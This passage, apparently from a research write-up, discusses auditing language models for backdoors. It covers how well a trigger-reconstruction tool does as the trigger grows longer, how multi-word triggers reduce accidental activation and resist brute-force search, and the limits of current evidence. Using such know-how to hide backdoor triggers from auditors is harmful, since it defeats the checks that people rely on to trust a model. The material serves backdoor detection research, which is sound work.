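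For one or two strings, the examples were as useful as ones labelled with the attacker's rule. For three to eight, the second model needed roughly three times as many examples. Some runs failed at nine strings, and most failed at ten. Blind guessing would have failed long before eight, so PICCOLO must have got some signal from incomplete triggers, even though the models were trained on counterexamples. However, the auditor knew the exact sentence that the backdoor produced, and PICCOLO had the model's weights.

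Attackers can also sharply reduce accidental activations by requiring several trigger tokens at once, as *Lethe* (2025) describes. The experimental backdoors in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) use a fixed sequence of three random words. With a vocabulary of 50,000, trying every such sequence would take about four years at a million queries a second, so an auditor would still need the model to respond to part of the sequence.

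Nearly all of this evidence comes from backdoors that researchers installed by ordinary training. Kaneko's theorem does not cover attackers who edit the weights directly. Collections of known attacks are also unlikely to include backdoors that no search can find.
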